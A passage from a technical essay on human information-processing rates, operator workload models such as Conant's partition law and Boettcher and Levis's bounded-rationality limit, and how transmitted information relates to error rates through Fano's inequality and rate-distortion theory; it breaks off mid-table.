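| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Information density and rate of speech |
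| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Drawings named after a half-second view |

Nine of the 12 entries lie between 4.9 and 18 bits per second, and the other three between 28 and 50. The highest is about ten times the lowest.

### Rates that rest on assumed entropies

Most of these figures come from multiplying a response rate by an assumed entropy. Hick computed T from actual responses, but nobody did this for the typist, the reader or the video-game player. Zheng and Meister assume that performance is free of errors, so that T equals the entropy of the source. Any error in the estimate of that entropy therefore carries over to the result.

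The entries for cards, binary digits and cubes are the most reliable in this respect, because the material is random and judges check the answer. However, a record counts only one successful attempt. If a competitor recalls the pack perfectly on one try in three, the average information transmitted per try is lower than the record implies.

Estimates of how much information speech carries depend heavily on the assumed entropy. A narrator speaking 160 words a minute transmits 13 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit, as assumed for the typist. The analysis of 17 languages gives 39 bits per second for ordinary speech, though Zheng and Meister acknowledge that this figure still includes much of the redundancy. Most of this threefold difference probably comes from how much context the listener is assumed to use in each calculation.

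The range for reading looks too high even at 1 bit per character. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 characters per second, not 28 to 45. The higher figure does not account for readers looking back at earlier words. Silent reading also produces no response, so the calculation measures the information in the text, not what the reader took from it.

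The estimate for objects comes from a 1956 experiment by G. Sziklai, in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one drawing, most people recognised two, and one person recognised three. If the drawings come from about 1,000 common nouns, each name carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give 20 bits per name, but that is the figure for two names. The half second covers only the time the drawings were visible, and people can keep working out what they saw after a picture disappears. If they took a full second in total, the rate would be 20 bits per second.

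The estimates for games are the roughest. Zheng and Meister allow 36 placements for a Tetris piece, or 5.2 bits, and three to four pieces per second for the best players. That makes 16 to 21 bits per second, not the 7 they give. For StarCraft, 1,000 actions a minute at 1 bit each make 16.7 bits per second, which matches their text, but their table has 10. They took the value of 1 bit per action from English spelling.

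Zheng and Meister consider their estimates reliable to within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar, who compare them with rates for the senses, put the accuracy at about an order of magnitude. Either is good enough for Zheng and Meister to ask why people put out so little of what their senses take in. A cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, has a signal range about 100 times its noise and a bandwidth of about 20 hertz. The Gaussian-channel formula gives it roughly 20 × log₂ (100²), or 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye together supply 1.6 billion. The ratio of this input to the behavioural rate is about 100 million, so an error of a factor of ten in the behavioural rate hardly affects their question, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether one operator can handle two consoles.

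### Which differences count as signal

The number of bits in a movement depends on how finely one measures it. A keystroke has a force, a duration and a path through the air, and recording each more precisely raises the entropy without limit. Zheng and Meister solve this by specifying a task and counting only the differences that affect it. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the duration of the keystroke is treated as noise, since holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 leaves the text the same.

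The rule is sensible, but it makes the rate depend on the task as well as the person. A pianist's timing and force are part of the music. If a pianist could reliably produce four different strengths of touch at 10 notes a second, that alone would add as much as 20 bits per second.

Dropping the rule altogether gives much larger estimates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, counts 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions (3.32 bits), and samples them 10 times a second. This gives 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But describing a person's posture takes that many bits only if every combination is equally likely and unrelated to the one before, and neither is true of a walking person. The calculation also doesn't show that the movements carry information about any signal.

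The comparison with the eye uses both ways of counting information. It counts every distinguishable voltage in the cones, whether or not anyone needs it, but only the choice of key for the typist. Part of the ratio of 100 million therefore comes from this difference in counting, although surely not most of it.

### The objection from unconscious movement

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the survey leaves out the signals people use without noticing to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 Sauerbrei and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and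 cell fate*, Cook (2026) cites the reply as an example of resistance to the survey but accepts the figure of 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister's survey discusses unconscious processing mainly as a matter of learning. They consider the objection that the images people see without noticing must leave a great deal of information in the brain, and answer it with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself to match. Even a perfect adjustment to the new range amounts to only log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable answer about what the brain stores, but it doesn't address how much information passes through somebody who is keeping their balance.

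In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an article on brain implants, Jiang (2026) offers a better defence, reading the 10 bits per second as the rate at which people choose among outcomes. Someone turning one face of a cube decides which face to turn, and grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch all serve that decision. They add bits only if they change what the person can choose to do. On this reading, Sauerbrei and the survey are both right because they count different things.

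For an operator the distinction is harder to maintain. Flying in gusty air consists largely of small corrections that the pilot makes without deliberating. By the data-rate theorem, stabilizing an unstable aircraft takes a minimum number of bits per second, whether or not the pilot is aware of supplying them. The measured rates for a single movement are modest, though. People who balanced a simulated pendulum with a joystick produced at most about 4.7 bits per second, noise included. Zheng and Meister also used published recordings of a tethered fly to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits per second for its twisting in response to a rotating scene. A total for the whole body would have to add up many such control loops and allow for joints that move together. It could well exceed 10 bits per second, but these measurements don't suggest that a person can produce hundreds through a single control.

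### A test with words

If a person has one fixed capacity, they should slow down in proportion to the information in each item. A typist limited to 10 bits per second should manage 10 characters of English per second, at 1 bit each, but only 2.1 random letters, at 4.7 bits each. Zheng and Meister report that typists slow down on random characters, but not whether they slow down by this much.

Reading aloud allows the same test. A word drawn at random from a list of 4 carries 2 bits, and a word from a list of 256 carries 8. If people read at a constant 10 bits per second, they should read five words a second from the short list and 1.25 from the long one. J. R. Pierce and J. E. Karlin of Bell Laboratories ran such experiments in 1957. Their readers read nearly the same number of words per second over a wide range of list sizes, so their throughput rose with the length of the list. The familiarity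 of the words and the number of syllables affected reading speed more than list length did. The highest rates were a little over 40 bits per second, about four times Zheng and Meister's figure.

This is the same pattern that Mowbray found with numerals, and it is hard to square with a constant. A reader who handles 8-bit words as quickly as 2-bit words was not working at capacity on the 2-bit words. The speed depended instead on how long it takes to recognise and pronounce a familiar word. A task can therefore yield a low rate just because each item supplies few bits, which is one possible reason why memorising binary digits comes last in the survey and memorising cards comes much higher. (The digits also took five minutes to view and the cards 13 seconds, so fatigue or the limits of memory may explain some of the difference.)

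In a 1961 book, Pierce called much of the psychological literature on information "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

### Other totals, and no known bottleneck

Recent authors do not agree on a total. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026), a paper on changing human behaviour, puts the output of conscious thought at 40 to 60 bits per second and treats it as the end of a funnel that begins with the senses. Xie and Alanwar list a 1980s estimate of at most 40 bits per second for conscious processing, and a more recent set of estimates that gives 52 for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. Most of these figures are closer to Pierce and Karlin's than to 10.

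An engineer can trace the capacity of a telephone line to its wire and amplifiers, but nobody has found the part of the brain that would impose a limit of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits information at about that rate, and they describe a decision-making model with only 2,000 simulated neurons that reproduces many results of perception experiments. They reject noisy neurons as an explanation for the low rate, which they regard as unexplained. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, but that the reason is unknown. Jiang is more cautious and leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans that existing tasks do not reveal.

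### Luce's objection

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce raised a more basic problem in 2003. He argued that there was a good reason information theory had left psychology little beyond the word "bit". Shannon's theory treats the possible messages as a set with no internal structure, so exchanging any two of them changes nothing, but the stimuli in a psychological experiment do have structure. With Laming's ten tones, for example, most errors were to the adjacent tone.

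Luce's evidence came from people's judgements of long series of tones. The correlation between successive judgements was almost perfect when the two tones were close in loudness or pitch, and about zero when they were far apart. Two sets of tones with the same entropy can therefore produce quite different behaviour, and no formula that contains only the probabilities of the tones can predict the difference.

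Laming published an information-theoretic account of choice reaction times in 1968 and wrote in 2001 that the idea did not work. He still found the measure useful because it lets researchers study a system without a model of its machinery. His *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* adds that psychologists have used several information functions, and that the right one depends on the question. Luce was less hopeful and did not expect early success with more than two stimuli.

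Research on colour words offers a partial answer. Xie and Alanwar cite work showing that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages are close to an information-theoretic optimum, meaning that they convey nearly as much about colour as any vocabulary of the same complexity could. Such calculations can account for similarity by representing a speaker's meaning as a spread of probability over neighbouring colours, so that a listener who pictures a slightly different red loses little information. The probabilities then contain the structure that Luce said was missing. A 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?*, took its title from Luce's question and revisited his argument by considering meaning. But the answer from colour research requires a model of which stimuli resemble each other, which has to come from psychology. It also concerns whole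 languages, not the speed or mistakes of one operator.

Luce's objection weakens the idea of a constant capacity more than it weakens the measurement of T. A confusion matrix for a given set of alarms still shows how much information gets through, but another set with the same entropy may not give the same result.

### What an engineer can use

Suppose an operator has to copy random four-digit codes from one screen to another. Each code carries 13.3 bits, so an operator who processes 10 bits per second could copy 45 codes a minute. That number would fall to 23 at 5 bits per second, the rate for choice reactions, and rise to 180 at 40 bits per second, near the top for reading. A station that receives 100 codes a minute could therefore need anywhere from one to five people, depending on which published rate applies.

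A measured rate for the actual task settles this, provided the measurement specifies three things:

- the display and controls, because a touchscreen and a mouse give different rates for the same person, and a brain implant that decodes intended handwriting gives only 1.5 bits per second;
- the code, because somebody who groups binary digits into familiar numbers remembers more of them;
- the level of practice, because months of training can remove most of the cost of extra alternatives.

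The test also has to resemble a normal shift. Zheng and Meister note that people rarely work at capacity, and that those who do are professionals in good conditions or competitors under pressure. The entries for cubes and cards are world records that took about 13 seconds each, and an operator on an eight-hour shift is unlikely to match them.

The figure of 10 bits per second is still useful as a rough check. A design that requires one person to make 200 bits of deliberate choices per second will fail, whichever estimate is right. The figure is too rough to predict whether a design that requires 8 or 20 will fail.

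Even an accurate measure of a person's total capacity would not show which information gets through. Meister points out that a driver who looks from the road to a mirror and then to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits each time, and that what the driver selects can change in a moment. An operator who is well within any plausible capacity may still miss an alarm because they were taking in information from another screen.

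## Processing load inside the operator, and overload

An operator who reads a panel of instruments and then decides whether to stop a pump transmits at most 1 bit, however many instruments there are. If the panel supplies 9 bits, the other 8 are lost and count as equivocation, whether or not the operator looked at them. But the operator may have worked hard on them, because a good decision often requires reading many values and then discarding most of the detail.

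A measure of effort therefore has to include what happens between the signal and the response. In the 1980s, Alexander Levis and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a model that measures this processing in bits and includes a limit on how fast a person can do it. They wanted to design military organisations in which nobody has more to process than they can manage.

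### Conant's partition law

The model rests on a law that R. C. Conant published in 1976. Levis (1983), in *Information Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, states it for a system with an input, an output and a number of internal variables. An internal variable is anything the system works out along the way, such as a reading that the operator remembers or the result of a comparison. Total activity, G, is the sum of the entropies of all the internal variables and the output. Conant's law divides it into four parts:

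G = Gₜ + G_b + G_c + Gₙ.

- Gₜ is the transmitted information, T.
- G_b is blocked information: what the internal variables reveal about the input but the output does not.
- G_c is coordination: the sum of the variables' separate entropies less the entropy of all of them taken together. It is large when the variables depend on one another.
- Gₙ is internal choice: the uncertainty about the variables that remains once the input is known.

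By the definition of coordination, G equals G_c plus the joint entropy of all the variables. This joint entropy is the entropy of the input plus a remainder, Gₙ. The input's entropy consists of the part that can be recovered from the output (Gₜ) and the rest (G_b). The law is therefore an identity that holds for any system, so no experiment on people could refute it.

Suppose an operator watches two lamps, each independently on half the time, and presses a key whenever exactly one is lit. The internal variables are the two lamp readings, which have 1 bit each. The response also has 1 bit, so G is 3 bits. The lamps supply 2 bits and the operator transmits 1, so 1 bit is blocked information. The three variables have 3 bits separately but only 2 together, because the two readings determine the response, so coordination is 1 bit. Internal choice is zero because the operator always responds in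 the same way to the same combination of readings.

Conant called Gₙ noise, but Levis points out that it need not be harmful. It can also be information that the operator adds to help reach a decision. Researchers later used Conant's law as the basis for a measure of a person's responsibility for an action.

### A two-stage operator

In *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality*, Boettcher and Levis (1981) applied the law to a trained person who repeatedly performs the same well-defined task. They followed the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon in dividing the work into two stages. The operator first turns the signal into a judgement of the situation (situation assessment), then chooses an action that suits this judgement (response selection). For example, an air-defence operator might work out how fast an aircraft is flying and then decide which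 missile to fire, if any.

The operator knows several procedures for each stage. A procedure is a fixed series of steps, such as calculations or comparisons, that always gives the same result for the same input. Its steps supply the internal variables. The operator picks an assessment procedure without regard to the signal, then a response procedure that may depend on the assessed situation.

A pure strategy settles all these choices in advance, while a mixed strategy leaves some of them to chance. With two assessment procedures, two response procedures and three possible situations, there are 2 × 2³ = 16 pure strategies. Gₙ is above zero only when the strategy is mixed. The model also assumes that the operator has finished learning and that each input is independent of the ones before it.

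Boettcher and Levis calculate errors separately from G, by comparing the operator's responses with a table of correct ones. Errors arise because the signal is an imperfect measurement of the real situation or because a procedure is too crude. The procedures contain no randomness, so this operator is not a noisy channel in Shannon's sense. An operator who follows a pure strategy makes the same mistake every time the same signal appears. More activity does not guarantee fewer errors, because an elaborate procedure can still be a bad one.

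### Where the activity comes from

Boettcher and Levis give an example with 486 equally likely inputs, which supply 8.9 bits. They list three strategies, all of them pure, so internal choice is zero in each. All amounts of information are in bits:

| Strategy | Error rate | Total activity, G | Coordination | Blocked | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 23% | 125.0 | 114.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
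| D2 | 25% | 118.8 | 109.9 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| D3 | 38% | 111.4 | 102.5 | 8.6 | 0.3 |

The parts of the first row add up to 123.4 bits, not 125.0, so at least one of its figures is a misprint. The difference is about 1% and does not change the order of the strategies.

Coordination makes up about 92% of the total in every row. A step whose result follows from earlier steps adds its entropy only to coordination. Long procedures consist mostly of such steps, so a few bits of input can produce more than a hundred bits of activity.

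An input-output measure would miss nearly all of this. An operator using D1 transmits 1.4 bits per input, about as much as the four-signal operator who is right 90% of the time. But D1 involves 125 bits of activity and gives the wrong response to almost a quarter of inputs.

### The limit F, and where overload begins

Simon used the term bounded rationality for the idea that people cannot find and weigh every option. Boettcher and Levis express it as a limit on the rate of processing:

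G/τ ≤ F.

Here τ is the average time between inputs, in seconds, and F is the most activity a particular person can sustain, in bits per second. An operator can use a strategy only if its G is no more than Fτ. Suppose F is 50 bits per second. D1 then needs at least 2.50 seconds per input, D2 needs 2.38 and D3 needs 2.23. (With a total of 123.4 bits, D1 would need 2.47.)

| Time between inputs, τ | Activity available, Fτ | Strategies that fit | Lowest error rate with one strategy |
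|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 150 bits | D1, D2, D3 | 23% |
| 2.4 s | 120 bits | D2, D3 | 25% |
| 2.3 s | 115 bits | D3 | 38% |
| 2.2 s | 110 bits | none | overload |

Shortening the interval between inputs from 3 seconds to 2.5 has no effect on errors, but shortening it by about another quarter of a second takes the operator from the best strategy to overload. An operator who copes well with the current pace may therefore be close to the point where no strategy works, and this is hard to tell from the error rate.

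Throughput doesn't show how close an operator is to overload. At one input every 2.5 seconds, an operator using D1 transmits 0.56 bits per second, about a ninth of the usual rate in choice-reaction experiments, but has no processing capacity to spare. F counts every internal step, so an F of 50 can't be compared with the throughput figures from earlier experiments or with the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour.

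The inequality shows where overload begins but not what the operator does next. *A Quantitative Approach to Modeling the Information Processing of NPP Operators* (Kim and Seong, 2002) lists the ways people cope with too much information. They may skip some inputs, answer less precisely, give an occasional wrong answer, put inputs aside for later, ignore certain features, recode the inputs more compactly, or give up. These lead to very different errors. For example, an operator may miss a fire alarm altogether by skipping inputs, or answer it late by putting them aside.

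### Why the best strategy may be a mixture

At one input every 2.3 seconds, the operator in the example has 115 bits of activity available per input. D2 needs 118.8 bits, so the operator cannot use it for every input. D3 leaves 3.6 bits unused but produces 38% errors. The operator can use D2 for some inputs and D3 for the rest, as long as the average activity stays below 115 bits.

If switching between procedures took no effort, the operator could use D2 on 49% of inputs, and the error rate would fall to 32%. But in the model, switching adds to the operator's load. If the operator uses one procedure for a share p of inputs, choosing between the two adds h(p) bits, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. Each internal variable in either procedure adds another h(p), which Boettcher and Levis interpret as the work of setting up a procedure again after using the other one. The added load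 is highest when the operator uses each procedure half the time, and zero when the operator always uses the same one.

Suppose D2 and D3 differ in one procedure, and each version has ten variables. The term h(p) then occurs 21 times, once for the choice and once for each of the 20 variables. The spare 3.6 bits now allow D2 on only about 2.4% of inputs, and the error rate falls from 38% to 37.7%. The extra load from using D2 shrinks to zero as p does, so some small share of D2 always fits within the spare capacity. The best feasible strategy at this pace is therefore always a mixture, but it may be hardly better than D3 alone.

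Without a limit on processing, mixing never reduces errors, because the error rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the error rates of its parts and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

Boettcher and Levis also consider a person who only needs to keep errors below an acceptable level rather than minimize them, which Simon called satisficing. If the operator in the example has to keep errors below 35% at one input every 2.3 seconds, D3 alone produces too many errors, and D1 and D2 each require too much processing for that pace. Only a mixture could meet the target, provided switching takes little enough effort.

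An operator who treats similar cases sometimes carefully and sometimes hastily may therefore be making good use of limited time. But the model assigns the careful treatment at random. A real operator would presumably save it for the difficult cases and do better, which is impossible in the basic model because the choice of assessment procedure cannot depend on the signal. Levis later let the choice depend on the signal when a decision aid processes the signal first.

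### Help from other people

A colleague's report gives an operator more to process, but it can still reduce the total load. Boettcher and Levis give the example of an operator who faces two equally likely situations and uses a different response procedure for each. Switching between procedures adds 1 bit per variable, since h(0.5) is 1, so two procedures with 20 variables each add 40 bits per input. If a colleague sends a second assessment and the operator's combined judgement is then always the same, the operator needs only one procedure and avoids the 40 bits. Combining the two assessments also takes activity, but the total falls if this takes less than 40 bits. The example is extreme, because this operator also gives the same response every time. A colleague can also do harm in this way, since a misleading report changes the response just as surely as a good one.

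A second paper, *On the Design of Information-Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations* (Boettcher and Levis, 1982), applies the model to teams of three who defend an area too large for one person. In one design, each member covers a third of the area, and neighbours share information about aircraft that cross their common boundary. In the other, two members cover half each, and a supervisor decides who deals with aircraft near the line between them. Each member has a separate limit F, so a team can fail because one person is overloaded, even if the other two have time to spare.

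### Is there a personal limit?

The model can predict overload only if people have a limit F that stays the same from task to task. In *Experimental Investigation of the Bounded Rationality Constraint* (1987), Louvet, Casey and Levis looked for such a limit with a simplified air-defence task. A screen showed four or seven approaching threats. Each had a fraction, its two-digit distance divided by its two-digit speed, and the participant had to find the threat that would arrive first, the one with the smallest fraction. Only two fractions were visible at a time. The participant picked the smaller, and a new fraction replaced the other, so four threats required three comparisons and seven required six.

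Most of the 21 participants were present or former MIT students. Each person did 24 trials with each number of threats at each of 12 time limits, which ranged from 0.75 to 3.5 seconds per comparison. A trial counted as correct only if the participant finished in time and chose the right threat.

If each comparison takes G bits and performance collapses once people have less than t* seconds for it, then F = G/t*. Louvet and colleagues measured t* but not G. For each person, they plotted the share of correct trials against the time allowed. Most of the curves were nearly flat at long times and fell steeply at shorter ones. An S-shaped curve accounted for 98% of the variation on average, compared with 75% for a straight line. They defined t* as the time at which the tangent to the steepest part of the curve reaches the plateau.

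| | Four threats | Seven threats |
|---|---|---|
| Average t* per comparison | 2.19 s | 2.23 s |
| Standard deviation between people | 0.77 s | 0.65 s |
| Lowest and highest t* | 0.96 s and 4.46 s | 1.26 s and 3.68 s |

The researchers conclude that everyone had a threshold, but an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of a limit in bits. Some comparisons take people longer than others, so the share of trials they finish in time will follow an S-shaped curve as the deadline goes from too short to ample, whatever makes them slow. The method also yields a threshold for any curve of this shape. Two people had thresholds above 3.5 seconds, the longest time in the experiment.

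The averages for four and seven threats are almost equal, and no participant did significantly better with one number than with the other. This shows that twice as many comparisons take about twice as long. Louvet and colleagues call this "modest evidence" that F is stable, and suggest measuring F on one task and applying it to others with a similar structure. They did not test whether the same F holds for a different kind of work, such as finding a fault.

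Differences between people matter more for design. Thresholds averaged 2.21 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.70, and their distribution was close to Gaussian. A designer who allowed 2.2 seconds per comparison would overload about half of such people. Keeping that share below about 2.5% would require 3.6 seconds.

### Two ways of comparing fractions

In *Experimental Design and Evaluation of Bounded Rationality Using Dimensional Analysis*, Jin and Levis (1989) calculated F itself, using data from 25 participants in the same experiment. They used the time people took instead of the time allowed, because people finish early when the deadline is generous. They also found that participants did the comparisons in different ways. Some, whom they call spontaneous, simplified each fraction as soon as it appeared and kept only what they needed to decide. Others, whom they call systematic, studied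 the raw numbers first and kept more of them in mind. Jin and Levis calculated G for each procedure.

| Group | People | Average G per trial | Average F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 10 | 212.6 bits | 45.3 bits/s |
| Systematic | 15 | 257.6 bits | 86.0 bits/s |

The systematic group seems to process information almost twice as fast as the spontaneous group, but part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. Dividing the average G by the average F gives roughly 4.7 seconds per trial for the spontaneous group at its limit and 3.0 for the systematic group. If both groups had the same G, the systematic group would still be faster, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

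The result also fits poorly with the idea that more activity takes more time, because the group with more to process per trial needed less time. People chose their own procedures, so the systematic group may just have been better at arithmetic. If so, a designer who knows only G cannot tell which of two operators will reach overload first.

### Diagnosing faults in a nuclear plant

Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology applied Conant's law to nuclear control rooms. An operator there may have to combine dozens of alarms and readings into a single diagnosis, so the output is a poor measure of the work. Kim and Seong (2003), in *A quantitative approach to modeling the information flow of diagnosis tasks*, divide the work into four stages: perception, identification, diagnosis and planning. They calculated the information flow, which corresponds to G, for seven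 diagnosis tasks in a plant's emergency procedures. Written procedures make this calculation easier because they set out at least some of the steps that an analyst would otherwise have to guess.

Kim and Seong's 2002 paper gives a small example of how much processing irrelevant information requires. The operator dismisses 1 bit immediately after reading it, which takes 2 bits of processing in all. Another 2 bits seem important at first, and the operator discards them only after working out what they mean, which takes 6.81 bits of processing, or about 3.4 for each irrelevant bit. By this measure, alarms that operators have to interpret before they can ignore them add more load than plainly irrelevant ones.

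The same paper sets internal choice to zero, on the grounds that operators do not create information independent of the plant. An operator who sees the same instrument readings would then always do the same thing. The calculation therefore leaves out lapses in things the operator usually gets right, and many of the mistakes people call human error are lapses of this kind.

*Investigation on applicability of information theory to prediction of operator performance*, by Kim, Lee and Seong (2003), tested the approach in three experiments. In two of them, the time people took to diagnose a fault rose in proportion to the calculated information flow. If people work as fast as the limit F allows, the time should equal G/F, so this result fits the prediction. But a diagnosis with a larger flow usually has more steps too, and almost any theory would predict that more steps take longer. A stricter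 test would compare diagnoses with the same number of steps but different entropies, much as Hyman kept the number of lights fixed and varied how predictable they were.

In the third experiment, the system controlled how fast information appeared, and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy. People were more accurate within a particular range of information rates than outside it. The limit F can explain why accuracy falls when information comes too fast, but not why it would be lower when information comes slowly, because more time lowers G/τ and so cannot push it above F.

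Boredom could explain the errors at low rates. Louvet and colleagues started from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform poorly under too little pressure as well as too much. Their curves did not fall at the longest times, but those were only 3.5 seconds per comparison, whereas a plant operator may wait hours for something to happen. A designer who relied on F alone would conclude that the quietest job is the safest.

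The law is also difficult to apply to accidents. Kim and Seong (2001), in *Information Theory-based Approach for Modeling the Cognitive Behavior of NPP operators*, report that Conant saw dangers in applying information theory to real systems. The theory assumes stationarity (the probabilities do not change over time) and ergodicity (one long record shows everything typical of the system). Kim and Seong answer that control-room work is restricted enough to follow regular patterns. That is reasonable for routine operation and for faults that the procedures cover, but it is least convincing in an unforeseen accident, when the plant's usual statistics no longer apply. Kim and Seong also acknowledge that the measure does not show whether information is correct, so a wrong diagnosis can have the same information flow as the right one.

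### How G depends on the analyst

The operator with two lamps had a total activity of 3 bits because the internal variables were the two readings. Another analyst might suppose that the operator counts the lit lamps and presses the key if the count is one. The count is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Including it raises the total activity to 4.5 bits, although the lamps, responses and errors are the same. The whole increase is in coordination, which also accounts for about 92% of the activity in Boettcher and Levis's example.

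Overcounting does not affect the model's predictions if the analyst overcounts every task in the same proportion. Suppose a test task involves 100 bits, and a person's performance collapses when they have less than 2 seconds to do it, so F is 50 bits per second. A new task with 150 bits should then need 3 seconds. An analyst who records every step in twice as much detail counts 200 bits for the test task and 300 for the new one, which gives an F of 100 bits per second and the same prediction of 3 seconds. But if the analyst uses the finer detail only for the new task, the prediction is 300/50, or 6 seconds. F is therefore meaningful only in relation to how the analyst described the test task. The model is most trustworthy for comparing similar tasks that the same analyst has described by the same rules.

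Even then the analyst has to know which procedure people follow, and the air-defence experiment shows how hard that is to control. Louvet and colleagues displayed only two fractions at a time and told participants to use the numbers rather than the positions on the screen, so that everyone would work the same way. Jin and Levis still found two procedures, with average totals that differed by 21%. Operators in a real control room have far more freedom in how they work.

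Rate-distortion models of limited decision makers avoid the problem by limiting only the information that responses carry about signals. But under these models, an operator who turns 9 bits of readings into a 1-bit decision has processed at most 1 bit.

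## From transmitted information to error rates

A safety engineer usually wants to know how often an operator will do the wrong thing. Transmitted information, T, does not measure this directly, because an informative response can still be wrong. T sets a minimum for the error rate, but the actual rate can be far higher. Reliability engineers therefore mostly use the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error on a defined task.

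### Informative but wrong, accurate but useless

Suppose an operator responds to four equally likely signals with four keys but has learned the keys in the wrong order, and always presses B for signal A, C for B, D for C and A for D. Every response is wrong, though relabeling the keys would correct every error. Anyone who knows this mapping can work out the signal from the key, so the equivocation is zero and T is the full 2 bits.

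A second operator checks a machine that has a fault on 1% of checks, and always reports that it is fine. This operator is right 99% of the time but transmits no information, since the report is the same with or without a fault. A third operator catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 2% of checks of a healthy machine. Accuracy falls to 98%, but T rises to 0.053 bits per check, about two thirds of the 0.081 bits available. Most plant managers would prefer the third operator, although the second makes half as many errors.

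### Fano's inequality

High equivocation does rule out a low error rate. If there are M possible signals and pₑ is the probability of an error, Fano's inequality states that

H(X|Y) ≤ h(pₑ) + pₑ log₂ (M − 1).

As before, h is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof. To be certain of the signal, an observer who has guessed it from the response must learn whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(pₑ) bits on average. In the fraction pₑ of cases where the guess was wrong, the observer must also learn which of the other M − 1 signals occurred, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The equivocation therefore can't exceed h(pₑ) + pₑ log₂(M − 1). The operator's own response counts as a guess, so the inequality applies to the operator as well as to anyone who reinterprets the responses.

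Take four equally likely signals and an equivocation of 0.5 bits. With an error rate of 7%, the right-hand side is only 0.48 bits, which is too small. It reaches 0.5 at about 7.4%, so no operator with this equivocation can make fewer errors than that. But many operators with the same equivocation make more:

| Operator | Equivocation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over the wrong responses | 0.5 bits | 7.4% |
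| Always right about A and B, but answers "C" to both C and D | 0.5 bits | 25% |
| Same as the first operator, but with the keys in the wrong order | 0.5 bits | 97.5% |

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the inequality as the largest equivocation that a given error rate allows. Operators reach this limit when their errors are spread evenly, as in the first worked example of a confusion matrix, where the operator had 10% errors and 0.63 bits of equivocation.

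A cruder version uses T directly. For M equally likely signals, as *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains,

pₑ ≥ 1 − (T + 1)/log₂ M.

If an operator has to identify one of 1,000 codes and transmits 5 bits, at least 40% of the answers are wrong, however they are relabelled. With only four signals and 1.5 bits transmitted, the formula gives a minimum of −25%, which is useless because an error rate can't be negative. This crude version of the formula helps mainly when there are many possible signals and much of the information is lost.

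### When some errors cost more than others

Fano's inequality counts every error equally. Rate-distortion theory, another branch of information theory that goes back to Shannon, instead assigns a cost c(x,y) to each combination of signal and response. It then finds the lowest average cost that any operator could achieve with at most R bits per response:

D(R) = min Σ p(x) p(y|x) c(x,y), over all p(y|x) with T ≤ R.

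For a decision between two equally likely alternatives where every error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate. The lowest possible error rate, pₑ, satisfies 1 − h(pₑ) = R. When R is half a bit per decision, at least 11% of decisions are wrong.

The answer changes when the two errors cause different losses. Suppose a machine is faulty half the time, and the operator has to stop it or let it run. Letting a faulty machine run causes a loss of 10, and stopping a healthy one causes a loss of 1.

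| Operator | T | Faults missed | Healthy machines stopped | Error rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops the machine | 0 bits | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Errs equally in both directions | 0.5 bits | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Makes the best use of half a bit | 0.5 bits | almost 0% | 29% | 15% | 0.15 |

The operator who errs equally in both directions makes the fewest errors but has the highest costs. Ignoring the instruments and always stopping would cost less. The best operator accepts more errors so that nearly all of them are cheap. An engineer can't use T alone to tell the best operator from the one who errs equally in both directions, and would pick the wrong one by looking only at the error rate.

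### The best policy for a limited operator

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested whether people use limited information in this economical way. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s of the world, where the state plays the part of the signal. Lai and Gershman measure the complexity of a policy by the T between states and actions. Using a simpler policy to stay within a limited capacity is called policy compression. If Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, the best policy within a given capacity is

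π*(a|s) ∝ P*(a) e^(βQ(s,a)).

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. P*(a) is how often the person chooses action a, averaged over all states. β rises with capacity. When β is near zero, the person ignores the state and chooses each action a with probability P*(a). When β is large, the person picks the most rewarding action in each state. P* depends on the policy and the policy depends on P*, so a computer has to update them in turn until they are consistent.

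Suppose signal A occurs 60% of the time, B and C occur 20% each, and a correct response earns 1 point. With e^β = 8, the formula gives this confusion matrix:

| Signal | Response A | Response B | Response C |
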